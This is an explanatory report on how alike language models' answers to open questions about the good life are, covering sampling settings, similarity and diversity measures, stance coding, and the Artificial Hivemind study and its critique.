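# How similar language models' answers about the good life are, across samples and across developers

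## What it means for answers about the good life to be the same

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People ask these models *good-life questions*, which are open questions about meaning, success, happiness or wellbeing with no single correct answer. The models answer in ordinary prose, so measuring how alike their answers are requires comparing texts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found strong resemblance both among answers from the same model and between answers from different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of that finding. Both papers studied open-ended prompts in general, such as requests for metaphors and mottos, and there are few measurements on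 good-life questions specifically.

Before any measuring, it helps to see how many things "the same answer" can mean. Take the question "What makes a life successful?" and three invented answers:

- **"You decide" (invented):** "Success depends on what matters to you. It might be your career, your health or your friendships. Only you can judge."
- **The paraphrase (invented):** "There is no universal yardstick here. Some people point to work, some to staying well, some to the company they keep, and the verdict is yours alone."
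- **"Your parents decide" (invented):** "Success depends on what matters to your parents. It might be your career, your health or your friendships. Only they can judge."

The paraphrase shares almost no words with "you decide", but it names the same things (work, health, friends) and leaves the decision to the same person. "Your parents decide" matches "you decide" almost word for word and also names those things, but it leaves the decision to someone else, so a reader who followed it would live differently.

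Answers can agree in *wording*, in *ideas*, or in *stance*, meaning who decides what counts as success. An answer that praised only solitude and sailing, then left the judgment to the reader, would share the stance of a "you decide" answer but none of its ideas.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) distinguishes form diversity (how to say it) from content diversity (what to say). It notes that varying the form while keeping the content is easy, but varying the content without changing the form is almost impossible. Differences in wording are therefore weak evidence of differences in ideas. The paper has no separate category for stance, which would fit as a subdivision of content.

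Any count of ideas also depends on a choice about how finely to divide them, which the text itself doesn't settle. "Raising children well" and "staying close to your parents" could count as two ideas or as one, family. Schaeffer and colleagues faced this problem when a language model labelled 750 metaphors for time by what each compares time to. Coarser labels would have merged "ocean" and "tide" into "river", while finer ones would have split "river", under which the labels already recorded 49 distinct claims about time.

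### Why one model gives different answers

A model asked the same question twice will usually produce two different texts. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) identifies the random choice of tokens as the clearest source of this variation inside the model. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. An early draw can affect everything after it, so an answer that opens with "There is no" will continue differently from one that opens with "A successful life".

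*Temperature* is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The table uses a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column shows what a top-p of 0.9 would keep.

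| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Tokens kept at top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 3 |

At temperature 2, the least likely token has a probability of nearly 8 percent, but top-p still removes it. The settings also interact, because top-p keeps a different set of tokens when it runs after temperature scaling than when it runs before (*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, 2026).

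Both settings act on tokens, not directly on ideas or stances. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, so a shortage of possible texts can't be the reason for similar answers. A model can use new wording every time and still always conclude "it depends on you" if most of the probable wordings lead to that conclusion.

At a temperature of zero, most software takes the most probable token at each step, so under fixed conditions the model repeats its answer exactly. A study run this way can compare models with each other but can't measure how much one model's answers vary. Answers can also vary for reasons other than random sampling. The company may update the model or group requests differently on its servers, and a chat product that remembers earlier conversations gives the model a different input, so it is no longer answering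 quite the same question.

Jiang and colleagues set temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.9 and took 50 answers per prompt from each model. Schaeffer and colleagues copied those settings except for Anthropic's models, where they set only the temperature because Anthropic advises against setting both at once. Comparisons between developers may therefore not hold the sampling quite constant, even when the researchers are careful.

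### Within one model and between models

An *answer pool* is all the answers to one question, whether from one model or several. Jiang and colleagues measure two properties of these pools. *Intra-model repetition* is the similarity among one model's repeated answers to the same question. *Inter-model homogeneity* is the similarity among different models' answers to the same question.

One overall figure for a pool can't separate the two. Schaeffer and colleagues show why by comparing two forests with the same number of trees and the same 50 species. In one, every small plot contains all 50 species, while in the other, each plot contains only one, which changes from plot to plot. A species count over the whole forest gives 50 in both cases.

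Models can be compared in the same way as plots. Suppose ten models each answer "What makes a life successful?" a hundred times, and each always recommends a different thing, such as wealth or service. The pooled answers contain ten ideas, but a person who uses only one model sees only one of them, however often they ask. If every model instead ranges evenly over all ten ideas, the pooled answers look identical, but asking the same model again brings new ideas, and switching to another company's model adds nothing that asking again would not. The worry behind the word "hivemind" is that neither asking again nor switching models helps, because all the models keep giving the same answer.

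### A checklist for the individualist template

If answers do agree in stance, one candidate for the shared stance is easy to recognise. The *individualist template* is an answer pattern that says the good life depends on the person and makes the person's own choice the authority on it. Counting it requires features that a coder (whoever labels the texts, a person or a model) can point to on the page. The checklist below is this reference's own working definition, not an established instrument:

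1. **Dependence clause.** A sentence to the effect that the answer varies from person to person.
2. **Self as authority.** A sentence that makes the individual the one who defines, chooses or judges.
3. **Life domains.** A list of areas such as work, health and relationships.
4. **Closing question.** A final question back to the user, such as "What matters most to you?"

The dependence clause and the self as authority make an answer individualist. The list of domains and the closing question are more like habits of format, because a sermon could also list family, work and health, and any conversational program may end with a question. Recording them helps to show whether answers share a format as well as a view. For the domains, a coder could start from the seven that *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses to grade models: character, relationships, faith, finance, happiness,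 meaning and health. Work has no heading of its own in that list, and a coder of answers about success would surely want to add it.

To show how the coding works, the table applies the checklist to a few published answers about the meaning of life. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 continue the words "The meaning of life is...". In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) print a reply to "What is the meaning of life?" from Human-Like-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model they had trained further to sound like a person.

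| Model | Dependence clause | Self as authority | Life domains | Closing question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | no | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Human-Like-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | yes | yes | yes | yes |

GPT-3 wrote that "it's up to each of us to find our own meaning in life". GPT-4 called meaning "subjective" and listed relationships, achievements and spiritual beliefs, but didn't say who decides what is meaningful. The small Llama model's answer had the full set of features. It called meaning "different for each person", used headings for connection, purpose, growth, joy and legacy, mentioned "finding your own unique purpose", and ended by asking what gives the user's life meaning.

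That last case is the neatest example but probably the least informative. Çalık and Akkus built their training data by having a larger Llama model answer each question twice, once under a casual prompt and once under a formal one, and then trained the small model to prefer the casual style. The casual prompt was for friendly chat and included the instruction to "keep the chat flowing with questions", so the answer's closing question may come directly from that prompt. All of the examples are single answers from old or small models, and two are continuations of a sentence. They show that the checklist can be applied and that an answer can meet some of its items without meeting others, but not how common the template is.

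Researchers have already coded free-text answers to other kinds of question for individualism. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) collected replies from three models, at temperature zero, to personal dilemmas ending in "What should I do?" and had language models score them on a scale from individualism to collectivism. *VISA* (2026) uses a judge model that must pick the more individualist of two responses. The judge's prompt doesn't define "individualism", although the companion prompt on survival and self-expression values describes both ends of that scale. A forced choice also can't record that two texts are equally individualist, which is the outcome of interest here. A checklist is cruder than a scale, but a second reader can check every mark against the text.

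An answer outside the template has to put the authority somewhere else. It might rest on duty (a successful life is one in which you met your obligations), on a family role (you were a good daughter or a good father), on religious authority (you lived as God commands), or on the judgement of the community (your neighbours have reason to honour you). Ordinary surveys contain standards like these. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave language models a questionnaire with an item on how important it is to have a job "respected by your family and friends", which is respect that only other people can give.

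The coder has to check how a word is used as well as whether it occurs. "Time with family makes many people happy" mentions family, but the standard is still the individual's happiness. "A successful man provides for his parents" makes the family role itself the standard. Similarly, including faith in a list of options presents religion as something a person might choose, which is very different from treating it as binding.

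### Menu answers

GPT-4's reply in the table is a *menu answer*, which lists several possibilities without committing to one. Menu answers are hard to classify because each one contains several views, yet all the menu answers in a pool can be alike.

The closest idea in the literature is *Overton pluralism*, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines as a model giving the whole spectrum of reasonable answers to a question, which it can do in a single response. On this view, a menu may be the right answer to a question about the good life. But even a long menu can leave out many of the views people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates *coverage*, the share of the views people support that the answer includes, from *validity*, the share of the answer's views that people support. Suppose people hold eight views of success: work, family, health,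 friendship, duty, obedience to God, standing in the community and service to strangers. A menu of the first four has perfect validity and a coverage of one half. If every answer in the pool offers those same four, the other four never appear.

A menu answer lists views without choosing between them, but other answers can do both. In the medical cases of *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models discussed most of the values on both sides (average coverage 0.86) and then recommended one course of action.

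The time metaphors studied by Schaeffer and colleagues show how much menus can distort a count, though they are not good-life answers. The prompt asked for one metaphor, but 132 of 750 responses offered several. Only 5 of the 15 models did this. Three of Google's Gemini models did it in more than 80 percent of their answers, and OpenAI's five models never did. Of the 37 things to which the responses compared time, 26 appeared only in menus. The spread of comparisons across all responses was equivalent to 6.23 equally common ones, but it fell to 1.86 among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85 percent of which used "river". The apparent variety therefore came largely from a few models that offered several metaphors at once. Menus may well be more common in good-life answers, since a good-life question doesn't ask for a single answer as that prompt did, but this is a guess.

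The same problem can arise with "What makes a life successful?". Suppose a hundred answers each list work, family, health and friendship, while in another hundred, 25 choose work, 25 family, 25 health and 25 friendship. A coder who counts every item finds four equally common ideas in both sets, although the first set repeats one answer a hundred times and the second contains real disagreement. Giving each list a single label, such as "it varies", distinguishes the two sets but leaves out which items were listed. A careful coder would record both the label and the items.

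An answer that offers a menu of views also needs a separate label for its stance. GPT-4's text reports that some people find meaning in one thing and some in another. A believer who thinks God's law settles the matter can accept that as a true report about people. The model-written answer in *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) also lists several views (happiness, knowledge, life as inherently meaningless), but it then concludes that meaning is something "each person must explore and define for themselves". The believer would have to reject that conclusion because it leaves the matter to each person rather than to God.

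## How similarity between answers is computed

Suppose a model answers "Name one meaning of life" ten times. Six answers say that you make your own purpose, two say love, one says serving God and one says raising a family. This example is small enough to work through with the measures researchers use on real answers. Some of those measures respond to wording and some, with varying success, to ideas, but none directly records which position an answer takes.

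### Shared words and phrases

The simplest measures count words. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and *distinct-n* is the share of a pool's n-grams that differ from each other:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

A value of 1 means that no phrase of that length occurs twice. *Self-BLEU* averages BLEU scores over the answers in a pool. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many word sequences two texts share, so a high Self-BLEU, by contrast, means repetitive wording.

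Neither measure can detect when two answers express the same idea in different words. "Choose your own path" and "Follow your family's path" contain eight words, six of them different, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.75. "Choose your own path" and "Decide for yourself how to live" have no words in common and score 1. Distinct-1 therefore rates the two answers that agree as more diverse than the two that disagree.

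### Cosine similarity and Rao's quadratic entropy

To get past the words, researchers turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. A separate model produces these lists, and its training tends to place texts with related meaning close together. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$:

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

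It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and values near 0 mean that the texts have little in common. Averaging over every pair in a pool of $n$ answers gives the mean pairwise cosine:

$$\bar c=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Some papers, such as *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), report one minus this average and call it diversity.

Ten answers make 45 pairs. In the invented pool, 15 pairs join two own-purpose answers and one pair joins the two love answers, so 16 pairs share an idea and 29 don't. Suppose that same-idea pairs score 0.88 and different-idea pairs 0.71. Then

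$$\bar c=\frac{16\times 0.88+29\times 0.71}{45}=0.77$$

The mean similarity would be 0.88 if all ten answers expressed one idea and 0.71 if they expressed ten different ideas, a range of only 0.17. The lower figure is realistic, since Schaeffer and colleagues measured medians of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same open-ended prompt. A reader who saw the ten answers' mean of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 would think that they mostly agree, although 64 percent of the pairs express different ideas.

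The mean also doesn't show how the ideas are distributed. With the same two scores, it is 0.79 both when ten answers are split evenly between two ideas and when seven answers share one idea and the other three each give a different one.

*Rao's quadratic entropy* is the average dissimilarity over all ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself:

$$Q=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

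The self-pairs contribute nothing to the sum, and removing them recovers the mean pairwise cosine, $\bar c = 1-\frac{n}{n-1}Q$. For the invented pool $Q$ is 0.207. It therefore detects exactly what the mean cosine detects, but it has the advantage that it can separate variety within models from variety between them. If every embedding has length 1, $Q$ equals the average squared distance of the answers from the pool's *centroid*, which is the average of all the embeddings. A variance of this kind divides into two parts. When every model contributes the same number of answers,

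$$Q_{\text{pool}}=Q_{\text{within}}+Q_{\text{between}}$$

$Q_{\text{within}}$ is the average of the $Q$ values computed for each model separately, and a low figure means that models tend to repeat themselves. $Q_{\text{between}}$ is the spread of the models' centroids, and a low figure suggests that different models give similar answers.

The two parts add up exactly to the pool total only if the centroids keep their original lengths. Schaeffer and colleagues plot a version that first rescales each centroid to length 1, and on their metaphors the two parts add up to about 0.375, compared with a pool total of 0.341.

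### Effective rank and the Vendi score

*Effective rank* asks in how many directions the answers spread, whatever the distance. The covariance matrix of the embeddings describes how they vary, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the amounts of variance along perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and

$$\text{ER}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and rises as the variation spreads over more directions. A similar measure, the *participation ratio*, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, gives less weight to directions with little variance.

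Effective rank is calculated from each direction's share of the total variance, so it doesn't reflect how far apart the answers are. Ten answers would have an effective rank of 9 if they all expressed one idea and every pair scored 0.88, and also if they expressed ten different ideas and every pair scored 0.71. In both cases the answers spread evenly in nine directions, the most that ten points allow.

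Something similar happened with real answers. Among the twelve metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, "time" had the highest mean cosine within models, making it the least diverse topic by that measure. But it was the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio, because the small differences among the river metaphors point in many directions. More varied phrasing can therefore raise effective rank even when the answers contain no new ideas.

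*The Vendi Score* (2022) starts instead from a matrix $K$ that holds the similarity of every answer to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. With $\lambda_i$ now standing for the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

It uses the same entropy formula as effective rank but doesn't subtract the average embedding first, so it still reflects how close together the answers are. It measures similarity in wording if the similarity matrix $K$ contains word overlaps, and similarity in whatever the embedding captures if $K$ contains cosines.

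### Clusters

A researcher can also look for groups of neighbouring embeddings and count them. Schaeffer and colleagues used three methods:

- **HDBSCAN** searches for regions where answers lie densely and treats isolated answers as noise. The user sets the smallest group that counts as a cluster.
- **A von Mises-Fisher mixture** treats each cluster as a round patch on the surface of a sphere. A patch with centre $\mu$ and tightness $\kappa$ has the density $f(x)=C(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot x}$, where $C(\kappa)$ is a scaling constant. The researcher fits the model with many different numbers of patches and keeps the number with the lowest value of $\text{BIC}=m\ln n-2\ln L$. Here $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and $m$ the number of quantities the fit can adjust, so an extra patch has to earn its place.
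- **The spectral eigengap** comes from a network that links each answer to its nearest neighbours, 20 of them in this case. The eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the links, go in ascending order $\lambda_1\le\lambda_2\le\dots$, and the number of clusters is the $k$ with the largest jump $\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k$.

The results of all these methods depend on their settings. With HDBSCAN, raising the minimum cluster size from 5 to 50 cut the median number of clusters across the metaphor topics from 32.5 to 4. Mixture models can also split a group too finely when the embeddings have many dimensions, and a network may have no clear largest jump.

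A cluster is a dense region of embeddings and does not necessarily correspond to a single idea. Two developers' models might express the same idea in such different styles that their answers form two clusters, or answers with different ideas might fall into one cluster because they share a style.

### Equivalence classifiers and idea labels

The remaining measures compare meaning more directly. An *equivalence classifier* predicts whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the one in NoveltyBench, a benchmark for the variety of model output, as a small language model trained to reproduce human annotators' judgements of pairs of outputs. The benchmark's score is the number of groups of equivalent answers. If the classifier agreed with the labels in the invented pool, the score would be four. It would still be four if the ten answers were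 spread more evenly over the same ideas, because the score does not depend on how common each idea is.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that the NoveltyBench classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81 on human judgements held back from its training. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen pair of equivalent answers above a randomly chosen non-equivalent pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

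A related kind of classifier performs *natural language inference*, which means judging whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses one to measure disagreement between answers, alongside cosine distance, word overlap and the Vendi score. Such a classifier might detect a conflict of stance, since "only you can judge" contradicts "only your parents can judge". But "love matters most" also contradicts "work matters most", which is a conflict of ideas, so a contradiction score would mix the two kinds of conflict.

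Idea labels need no embeddings at all. A person or a model reads each answer and names its main idea, and the shares $p_i$ of the labels give the *effective number of ideas*, the number of equally common ideas that would have the same Shannon entropy $H$:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad N=e^{H}$$

The shares in the invented pool are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 1.089 and an effective number of 2.97. The pool is about as varied as one with three equally common ideas, but a single idea accounts for most of it, so the share of the most common label is also worth reporting. Merging love and raising a family into one label would lower the effective number to 2.45.

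The effective number is a special case of the Vendi score. If $K$ has a 1 for every pair with the same label and a 0 for every other pair, the eigenvalues of $K/n$ are the label shares (plus zeros), and the formula returns 2.97. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) develops this connection for Hill numbers, a wider family of diversity indices from ecology that are computed from the species' shares and ignore how similar the species are.

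The Vendi score behaves quite differently when $K$ contains cosines, as the table shows for the invented pool and its two extremes. All three rows use the same pair scores as before, 0.88 for two answers that share an idea and 0.71 otherwise.

| Ten answers | Mean cosine | Rao's Q | Effective rank | Vendi score (cosine) | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one idea | 0.88 | 0.108 | 9.00 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
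| Split 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.77 | 0.207 | 6.95 | 2.47 | 2.97 |
| Ten different ideas | 0.71 | 0.261 | 9.00 | 3.15 | 10.00 |

Ten unrelated ideas get a Vendi score of barely 3, because answers to the same question are close together in the embedding space regardless of their content. The score is therefore not a count of ideas.

Labels also depend on who assigns them. To check the labels on the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues had a second instance of the labelling model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, label 100 random responses without seeing the first instance's labels. After they matched synonyms, the second instance's main label was among the first instance's labels for all 100 responses, and for 96 of 100 from an older pool by Jiang and colleagues. The agreement was good, but the same model produced both sets of labels and the task was easy, since most of the responses mention a river.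 Deciding whether "find what fulfils you" and "use your gifts" express the same idea seems harder.

### Why no score says what the answers share

Swapping the labels in the invented pool could give six answers about serving God, two about raising a family, one about love and one about making your own purpose. If the pair scores stay the same, so does every number in the middle row of the table. The first pool leans heavily towards the individual's own choice and the second towards religious duty, but a researcher would have to read the answers to tell them apart, because the scores measure only how concentrated a pool is.

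Differences in stance also make similarity harder to measure. "Choose your own path" and "follow your family's path" share a topic, an image and a grammatical form, but the first tells people to follow their own judgment and the second tells them to follow their family's.

Embeddings tend to miss this kind of opposition. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of the problem to how people define similarity. On the usual scale, 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic but aren't equivalent, and 1 that they are completely equivalent. The scale depends mainly on topic and doesn't account separately for negation, even though a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

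*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of cosine similarity failing to track meaning. It compares a long sentence about research grants with a near-copy that says funding "may very well be" available instead of "may be". Their cosine similarity is 0.96 under an embedding model called SONAR. Negating one of the two sentences raises it to 0.98. This is a single example, chosen to make a point, and it doesn't establish how often negation raises similarity.

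An embedding may still contain information about stance. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that a linear projection onto about 20 dimensions could recover people's preferences from embeddings of public deliberation texts, without retraining the embedding model. Plain cosine similarity gives those dimensions no special weight, so differences in topic may outweigh differences in stance. A researcher could look for a similar projection for good-life answers, but would need a set of answers already coded for stance.

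Pairs of texts that differ only in stance offer a more direct test of whether an embedding detects stance. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) applies such a test to debates. An embedding model has to find arguments that take a requested side on a claim, and the hardest wrong answers are arguments for the opposite side of the same claim, because they share so much vocabulary with the right ones. The test is easy to adapt to good-life answers. An embedding that could detect stance would have to place "choose your own path" nearer to "decide for yourself how to live" than to "follow your family's path", and do the same for many such triples. Without such a test, stance has to be coded separately, with something like the checklist for the individualist template.

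### How the measures compare with human judgement

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant tested whether diversity measures can distinguish differences in content from differences in wording. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different in content as possible. The workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. In one of the rephrased sets, all five responses to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" are ways of saying "not much".

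A good measure should score the first kind of set higher. Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and computed the rank correlation between each measure's score and the kind of set, where 0 means no relation. The table shows the results for distinct-n, cosine similarity of Sentence-BERT embeddings, and human raters who scored each set as a whole.

| Task | Distinct-n | Sentence-BERT cosine | Human raters |
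|---|---|---|---|
| Endings for a short story | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Continuations of three words | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Cosine similarity is much better than word counts at detecting differences in content, but somewhat worse than people. Part of its success comes from differences in wording, however. When Tevet and Berant selected sets in which wording gave no clue to content, the scores for word counts dropped to near zero, as they should, and every measure built on a neural network also did substantially worse.

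In a second test, the machine-written texts differed in sampling temperature instead, and the word counts did better than the human raters. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text.

Human ratings of diversity are also imperfect. In pilot runs, Tevet and Berant's raters judged low-quality sets to be less diverse and struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Averaging their ratings of separate pairs worked less well than asking them about the whole set, and cost three times as much.

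The mathematical case against cosine comes from Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study linear models of the kind that recommend films, which learn one embedding for each user and one for each item and predict a user's interest from the product of the two. Under one common training objective, the model can stretch a dimension of the item embeddings and shrink the same dimension of the user embeddings without changing any prediction, but this changes the cosines between items. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Stretching the first dimension by a factor of three moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8, and nothing in the data favours either value.

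Steck and colleagues' proof covers only linear models, and a second common training objective removes the ambiguity. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them. One remedy they propose is to train a model on cosine similarity from the start. Their result is a good reason to check what cosine similarity measures in a given embedding model, but it doesn't show that cosine similarities between answers are meaningless.

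*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The study varied the number of topics (variety), how evenly the sentences were spread over them (balance) and how far apart the topics were (disparity), one at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Mean pairwise distance, which is the mean cosine turned into a dissimilarity, did well on simulated data, but its average correlation roughly halved on real text. Su and colleagues advise against using it. Their advice also applies to Rao's quadratic entropy, since the two always give the same ranking when collections are the same size. The Vendi score did better, with an average correlation of 0.77. Graph Entropy, which turns the embeddings into a network and summarises its structure, did best, at 0.88.

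Some of these results depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. Su and colleagues also used single sentences with known topics, whereas an answer about the good life may be several paragraphs long and a pool may contain only 50 answers. It is unknown whether their ranking of the measures holds for such pools.

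An embedding can also be built to capture something other than meaning, such as style, and this choice can change the result. *emb-diversity* (2026), a paper on a software package for these measures, compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model-written ones on the same topics. With an embedding for meaning, the model-written essays were about as varied as the human ones (mean pairwise distance of 0.824 versus 0.825). With an embedding for style, they were far less varied (0.089 versus 0.348).

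Schaeffer and colleagues ran the test most relevant to this report, since it uses model answers to open-ended prompts and the same embedding model as the original hivemind study. They measured how well the cosine similarity between two answers predicts whether a language model gave both the same idea label. Across 15 prompts the median AUC was 0.727, meaning that a pair sharing an idea had a higher cosine than a pair that didn't about 73 percent of the time. This makes cosine useful for averages over thousands of pairs but poor for judging any single pair.

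*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found a similar gap between averages and single cases in creative writing. Over 60 experimental conditions, an embedding measure of novelty and a language model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.91. They agreed much less on which of ten responses to the same prompt was most novel.

None of these tests used questions about the good life. People's views on the good life differ in stance as well as topic, so cosine similarity is unlikely to work better on them than on metaphors or Wikipedia sentences.

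### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to judge how similar or diverse a pool of answers is. Schaeffer and colleagues call this circular when the pool comes from language models. They cite evidence that model judges rate text more favorably when it resembles their own, and that their ratings shift with the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge. If the judge shares a bias with the models under study, its ratings can't reveal it. In a hypothetical case, a judge that treats "it depends on you" as neutral might record no stance in a hundred answers that all take that one. For answers about the good life, this kind of error would matter most.

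The problem can also arise earlier, when researchers validate a measure. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) compares diversity metrics with ratings from a language model, on the grounds that human ratings cost too much at scale and tend to confuse diversity with quality. It also has people check the model's ratings, a sensible precaution because a metric could otherwise score well just by sharing the model's biases. Model judges can also confuse diversity with quality. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), the judge often rated poor text as less diverse, much as Tevet and Berant's human raters had done.

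*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a small study that gives some support for using model judges. People and a model judge compared two sets of four responses and said which was more diverse, and they agreed on most prompts. But one set in each comparison came from a model trained to give varied responses, and noticing that difference is easier than deciding whether two answers about the meaning of life appeal to the same authority.

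How much circularity matters depends on the judge's task. A second reader can check a label such as "serving God" against the text, but not a similarity rating of 7 out of 10, and Schaeffer and colleagues use this point to defend having a model label responses. Their labeller produced none of the responses it read, although six of the fifteen models in their newer pool came from the same company as the labeller. They recommend collecting human similarity judgements on matched sets of answers and testing every candidate measure against them. For good-life questions, those sets would need to include answers that agree on everything except who decides.

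## Repeated sampling of many models on the same open questions

Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, for a total of at least 350,000 answers. They compared the answers by mean pairwise cosine similarity. They didn't choose the prompts for relevance to the good life, so nearly all of their results describe open-ended prompts in general.

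### Where the prompts came from

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They kept 37,426 single messages to GPT-4 models, all in English, non-toxic and between 15 and 200 characters long. OpenAI's GPT-4o then removed greetings, gibberish and questions about the model itself, clarified unclear wording, and classified each remaining query as having one best answer or several equally valid ones. This left 26,070 open-ended queries, which form the Infinity-Chat dataset, and 8,817 closed ones, such as "Is a single cell visible under a microscope?"

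A language model had classified which queries were open-ended, so the researchers checked its classifications with people. They recruited 86 participants through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and had three of them judge each of 100 queries. A majority called 89 of the queries open-ended, and at least one person said the same of each of the other 11. The participants also estimated how many reasonable answers each query allowed. About 35 percent of their estimates were "more than 20", but 19 percent were "fewer than 3", and similar responses to a query with so few reasonable answers are hardly a failing.

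The models answered 100 prompts that Jiang and colleagues selected as representative of the full set. GPT-4o labelled 58 percent of that set as creative writing, and many of the examples in the paper are small commercial writing tasks, such as a headline for a recycling company or an advertisement for a car-cleaning service.

### Fifty answers from one model

For each combination of model and prompt, Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty answers. In the main text they report on 25 models, the largest or strongest of each family, which gives 2,500 averages. Of these, 79 percent are above 0.8 and 44 percent are above 0.9. The 79 percent is a share of the combinations of model and prompt, so it doesn't mean that 79 percent of answers repeat each other.

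They also paired answers at random from the whole collection, so the two answers usually responded to different prompts, and every average similarity fell between 0.1 and 0.2. They offer this range as a rough reference for the other scores, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a stricter comparison removes much of the apparent homogeneity. They also dispute the study's best-known example, in which metaphors for time fall into two clusters.

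Over the full list of models, the share of averages above 0.8 drops from 79 to about 70 percent, mostly because of small models. The pattern is clearest in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, which comes in eight sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Qwen1.5 model, billions of parameters | Prompts with mean similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 of 100 |
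| 1.8 | 53 |
| 4 | 52 |
| 7 | 66 |
| 14 | 70 |
| 32 | 74 |
| 72 | 85 |
| 110 | 84 |

Qwen2.5 shows a similar rise, from 24 prompts for the smallest model to 80 for the second largest and 74 for the largest. A small model might cover more ideas or just write less coherently, and average cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between the two. Either way, the 79 percent probably better reflects what people encountered in practice, since the main text focuses on the larger models.

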